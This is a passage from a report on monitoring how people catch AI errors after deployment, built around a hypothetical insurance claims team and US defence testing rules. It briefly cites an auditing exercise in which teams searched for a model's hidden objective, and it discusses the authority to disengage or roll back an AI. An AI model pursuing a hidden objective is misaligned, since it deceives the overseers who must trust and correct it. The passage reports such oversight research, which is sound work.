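Random assignment guards against this. Five randomly chosen reviewers can take the training first and the others a month or two later, with both groups reviewing the same seeded cases. With 50 AI errors per group, the difference in catch rates has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so only a very large effect would be clear. With 200, the margin is about ten points. The test must use errors that weren't in the training, or reviewers may remember the examples and still miss other errors of the same kind.

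The company should decide beforehand what counts as success, including what must not get worse. For the claims team, that could be a catch rate of at least 55% with an acceptance rate no lower than 97%. Without a limit on acceptance, a session that only made reviewers suspicious of everything would pass. The check should also cover time per claim.

A good result the day after training doesn't show that the improvement will last for months. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes research over several weeks in which AI help brought immediate gains, but people's accuracy before they received help did not detectably improve from session to session. The company could repeat its measurement after one, three and six months, using different cases of similar difficulty. If the catch rate rose but is back at 40% after six months, the company can repeat the training twice a year,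 provided the gains justify the cost. If the rate never rose, repeating the session is unlikely to help, and the tester should revisit the diagnosis.

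## Who monitors, how often, and under which rules

Someone needs enough time, data and authority to find the cause of a decline and test a remedy. An organisation that waits for its first alarm before arranging these may discover that its supplier holds the records it needs, or that nobody has the power to switch the AI off. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

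### What to settle before deployment

The organisation should first write a post-launch test strategy that states what it will measure, which events will lead to a new test and who will carry it out. DoD's December 2024 manual on operational testing is a useful model. It makes each programme manager responsible for a post-deployment plan, including the criteria that trigger further testing. The test strategy must also explain how testers will evaluate human-machine teaming and which measures they will repeat as the system's sensors and data or the enemy's threats change.

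Logging has to work from the first day, because nobody can reconstruct a baseline later without those records. A NIST participant said that suppliers need their customers' support to build monitoring features, since customers otherwise have no incentive to pay for them. The buyer should therefore make logging a condition of the purchase.

The contract also has to give testers access to data. The DoD manual tells test organisations to work with the programme manager on contract terms that cover the developer's computing environment, training and validation data, and training method, as well as the model's trained parameters. Testers must also hold back a set of test data that the developer never sees. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without data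 access failed.

The hypothetical claims company is unlikely to get a large supplier's trained parameters, but it can monitor its reviewers without them. It needs advance notice of changes, a version number on every output, and a period when it can run both the old and new versions on its stored claims. It should also secure the right to show the outputs to an outside tester.

Testers also need access to users. Before launch, the company can agree with its reviewers on how many hours of tests and interviews to expect each year, and include those hours in the staffing plan. Otherwise, the team will put off tests to process claims when it is busiest, which is when its catch rate is most likely to fall.

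Finally, the company has to decide who can restrict or stop the AI. The DoD manual calls for testers to support both automated systems that raise an alert or disengage the AI and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Suspending the AI would more than double the claims team's wrong decisions, so a tester shouldn't be able to order a suspension alone. But the tester could be allowed to withhold the AI's advice on one kind of claim for a few days while a senior manager who doesn't run the claims department decides what to do next.

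### Who should monitor

The organisation that uses the AI, its supplier and an independent tester each see a different part of the team's work and have a different interest in the result.

| | Sees easily | Has trouble seeing | Gains from a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The model, its updates and faults that several customers report | What users decide and whether they were right | Sales and renewed contracts |
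| Deploying organisation | Its staff, its workload and the final outcomes | The inside of the model and unannounced updates | Credit for the managers who bought the AI |
| Independent tester | Whatever the contract and the staff allow | Habits that develop between visits | Little directly, but may want to be hired again |

The supplier can't monitor teaming quality on its own. Rao and colleagues cite research that found developers do not know how people use their models unless a deploying organisation monitors this use and shares what it learns. Suppliers also have little incentive to report incidents that could embarrass them.

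The deploying organisation is best placed to do the routine monitoring because it has both the reviewers and the outcomes. It also pays for the errors, so it has a reason to want accurate results. Its individual managers may not share that reason. If the claims manager promised that the AI would save money, a low catch rate would reflect badly on the manager, even though the company would benefit from knowing about it. A NIST participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring after so many compliance failures.

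An independent tester has less to lose from a bad result but usually has access to less information. Another participant said that third-party evaluations are often "one-off events", so they are poorly suited to detecting gradual change. A sensible division is for the company to collect the data every week and for an outsider to re-judge a sample of the same claims once or twice a year. The outsider should choose the sample and report to someone above the claims manager. If the outsider finds many more errors than the company's own expert did, the weekly figures are too favourable.

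### How often to test

With a fixed schedule, nobody has to decide whether a test is necessary, so a manager under pressure can't easily put the test off. But it is a slow way to detect a decline. If the claims team takes a test every six months and its catch rate falls at a random time in between, the decline lasts three months on average before anyone measures it. A fall from 60% to 40% would let through about 260 extra errors in that time.

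Tests triggered by an event can be much quicker because they can be limited to what the event could have changed. An update, a new task, a new unit or an incident should each lead to a test. A second office that starts using the AI needs its own baseline, since its reviewers may work differently. A single incident may be bad luck, so the company should first check whether similar errors are getting through. Triggers depend on someone noticing an event, so they can miss gradual changes that don't produce one, such as reviewers slowly ceasing to open files.

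Continuous monitoring covers that gap, but one NIST participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For the claims team, it means weekly, because the expert finds only about five AI errors a week and hourly checks of the catch rate would add nothing. An automatic alert can use logs to report within minutes that the AI is down, because that requires no expert judgement.

The company therefore needs all three. In this sample calendar, the hours are invented and the supplier updates its model twice in the year.

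| When | Work (illustrative) | Reviewer hours a year | Tester and expert hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | Read the logs and charts, and run 50 stored claims to detect silent updates | 0 | 52 |
| Every week | Re-review 50 random claims | 0 | 650 |
| January | Use audit | 10 | 40 |
| March and September | Eight closed claims per reviewer without the AI | 40 | 10 |
| April and October | Three days of observation and a short survey | 2 | 42 |
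| June and November | Test the supplier's update with users | 100 | 70 |
| December | Compare the year with the first baseline and review the thresholds | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | | **162** | **884** |

The reviewers would spend about 0.9% of their working year on monitoring. At $20 an hour for reviewers and $40 for testers and experts, the programme would cost about $38,600. A fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% costs $4,000 a week, so the programme pays for itself if it ends one such decline about ten weeks before the company would otherwise have noticed it.

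Weekly re-review takes more than 60% of the hours, so it is the obvious place to save money. Halving it would save $13,000 a year but double the time needed to detect that fall, from eight weeks to 16. The extra eight weeks would cost $32,000. Halving the re-reviews therefore makes financial sense only if the company expects such a fall less than once every two and a half years.

The calendar doesn't include time for investigating alarms. Finding the cause of one can take 100 hours or more, as the earlier comparison of two AI versions with new and experienced reviewers did, so the budget needs a reserve. The two rounds of claims that reviewers decide without the AI can reveal only a large loss of skill, because with 80 decisions in each round, a fall in accuracy of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be chance.

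### What United States defence policy requires

The idea that military testing should continue after fielding is older than the current rules. The 2023 National Academies committee notes that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended in 2021 that the services make testing a continuous part of deployment, training and maintenance.

The rules for testing before fielding cover users in some detail. A 2020 instruction, extracted in the Department of Defense (DoD) document *HSI 5000.89 TE* (2023), requires developmental testers to plan for real operators working through complete scenarios in a controlled setting. The DoD manual on operational testing also requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for. Testers must also evaluate whether users recognise and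 react to unexpected behaviour, which is close to measuring a catch rate.

After fielding, the manual's emphasis shifts to the AI. It requires testers to support the evaluation of any change in operational effectiveness, such as those caused by model updates or model drift. It also calls for timely detection of data drift, a change in the AI's inputs, and for a plan to identify changes in the design or environment that may require more testing. The manual counts human-machine teaming as part of effectiveness, so the evaluation requirement seems to cover a team that gets worse because its members stop checking the AI's work. But the manual does not name such a change as a trigger for more testing, and a programme manager who wrote triggers only for updates and new data could probably claim to have complied.

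The Pentagon's Responsible AI toolkit is more explicit. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* tells users to continuously monitor changes in operational context and "human degradation/deskilling, error, and misuse". According to the manual, operational testing will be integrated into the toolkit's life cycle, which gives testers a basis for insisting on these checks.

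As issued in 2024, the manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own choices. DoD promised to add both when test procedures mature. The most detailed rules on human-machine teaming therefore do not cover a unit that uses a chatbot to summarise intelligence. Testers of autonomous weapons that the manual does cover must also meet Directive 3000.09, DoD's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

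The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports continuous validation of learning systems in the field. It notes that rapid configuration changes make it hard to generalise from any particular test. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing of systems that act physically in the world, including tests during operations. It does not cover decision aids, which only advise people. It states that the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature", and that concepts of operations for autonomous systems are often too vague or inconsistent to test.

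### Civilian rules

Rao and colleagues cite OMB M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House budget office, as the source of continuous monitoring requirements for US civilian agencies.

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for a high-risk system between its developer and the organisation that deploys it. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware that they may rely on its output too much. The developer must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale. The deploying organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system in use. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

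The Act sets no minimum share of the AI's errors that overseers must catch. A company could train its overseers well and give them the power to reject the AI's output, yet not know whether they still notice its errors a year later. The duty to monitor the system would be a reason to find out, but a company could also read that duty as covering only the AI.

The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes to an AI medical device, so that the manufacturer does not need a new application for each change in the plan. This removes a delay, but a hospital may still need its own test of how doctors work with the changed device. In 2025, the agency asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, though the request created no new duties.

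### Fast fielding and re-testing

In January 2026, the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that emphasizes speed. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, says CDAO must arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the strategy as making this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a stricter rule, under which the newest models must reach troops within 30 days. The difference matters to testers because the first rule would let the department take longer than 30 days to decide whether to accept a model. Under either version, the rule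 applies mostly to generative models, which the 2024 manual leaves out.

The department also measures speed more closely. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, CDAO will define measures of deployment speed for the most important projects and report on them at least monthly. If a programme reports its speed every month but its users' catch rate once a year or never, its managers will naturally pay more attention to speed.

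In its strategy, the Department of War (2026) orders its branches to deliver catalogues of their data to CDAO within 30 days, and Holland & Knight say that officials who refuse a request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. The purpose is to make more use of AI, but the same access could make it easier for testers to link an AI's outputs to users' decisions.

#### The case for speed

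While a new system waits to be tested, no one can use it, and the old version may be getting worse. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's former AI centre, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that military AI needs regular updates, especially in a war. Without them, it goes out of date, the enemy learns to corrupt it, and it can become "worse than not having AI in the first place". He expects updates within hours or days, whereas the military's older software received them every couple of years.

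Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, worries in the same article about "getting bogged down in process". He says an AI for personnel administration shouldn't have to pass the same tests as a weapon. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

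#### The case for testing

Hegseth's trade works only if the risk stays in acquisition. A fault that nobody finds before fielding becomes an operational risk, and Shanahan himself warns that rushing systems out to keep up with China will mean discovering on the battlefield that some do not work as intended.

Wallin describes a fault that only a test with people revealed. An AI for dogfighting, developed by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, easily beat a human pilot in simulation. The agency then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot who could switch it off. When pilots did so, the reason was often the unusual manoeuvres that had excited its developers in the simulator. Wallin concludes that developers should involve operators much earlier, which could also save time because the developers would have learned sooner what pilots would tolerate.

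#### How long a test is worth waiting for

The claims team's numbers show how both sides can be right. Suppose a good update saves $1,800 a week by preventing nine wrong decisions, and a bad one loses $1,000 a week by adding five. Without a test, a bad update stays in use for ten weeks before the chart raises an alarm. A test costs $2,400 in staff time and catches every bad update.

If the test delays each update by a week, it is worth doing when more than about 36% of updates are bad. If it delays them by four weeks, the threshold rises to about 56%. If every error does ten times as much harm, the two thresholds fall to about 17% and 43%. Higher stakes therefore favour testing, especially quick testing, because they also make delay more harmful. The calculation leaves out irreversible disasters, which would justify a longer wait.

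A company that already has stored claims, available experts and an agreement with its reviewers could run such a test in a week, well within 30 days. Frequent updates would be a bigger problem than the deadline. If the supplier released a new model every month, testing each one would take 1,020 hours a year instead of 170. And if reviewers need ten weeks to learn a new version's errors, the next version would always arrive before they finished. The company could reasonably skip some releases, even if each was better than the last.

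#### Fewer independent testers

The Pentagon wants to field AI faster, but it has reduced the office that checks its tests. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. That was about half the 94 people who worked there at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

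The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, measures the cut in civilian staff from the 126 posts DOT&E was authorised to fill, which makes it about three-quarters. Military Times reports that staffing recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes DOT&E oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed testing or cancellation. But as of February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route, and its staff told GAO that they were covering more programmes, often outside their expertise. GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify a case of this, and its figures cover weapons of all kinds, so they don't show how many human-AI teams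 now go untested.

Outsiders can also see less of what the office finds. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. The department says in The Straits Times' *Pentagon restricts access to weapons testing reports* (2026) that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The risk is real, but the public loses a main source of information about whether weapons work. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says the law requires the office to publish the annual reports online, and two senior Democrats in Congress have demanded an explanation.

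The division in charge of the Responsible AI toolkit's wider programme is also short of staff. According to The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026), which relays press accounts of an October 2026 GAO report, the division had filled three of its ten posts by February. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's Responsible AI plan were still incomplete. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage, but CDAO officials said they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

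With fewer central testers and more frequent updates, the military may have to do more of the testing within units. Shanahan suggests training some members of each unit to test AI and giving them a qualification like the one graduates of the Air Force's weapons school receive. These testers would see how their colleagues use the system and could test an update the day it arrived. But they would answer to a commander who may want the update immediately, so a central office would still need to check a sample of their results.
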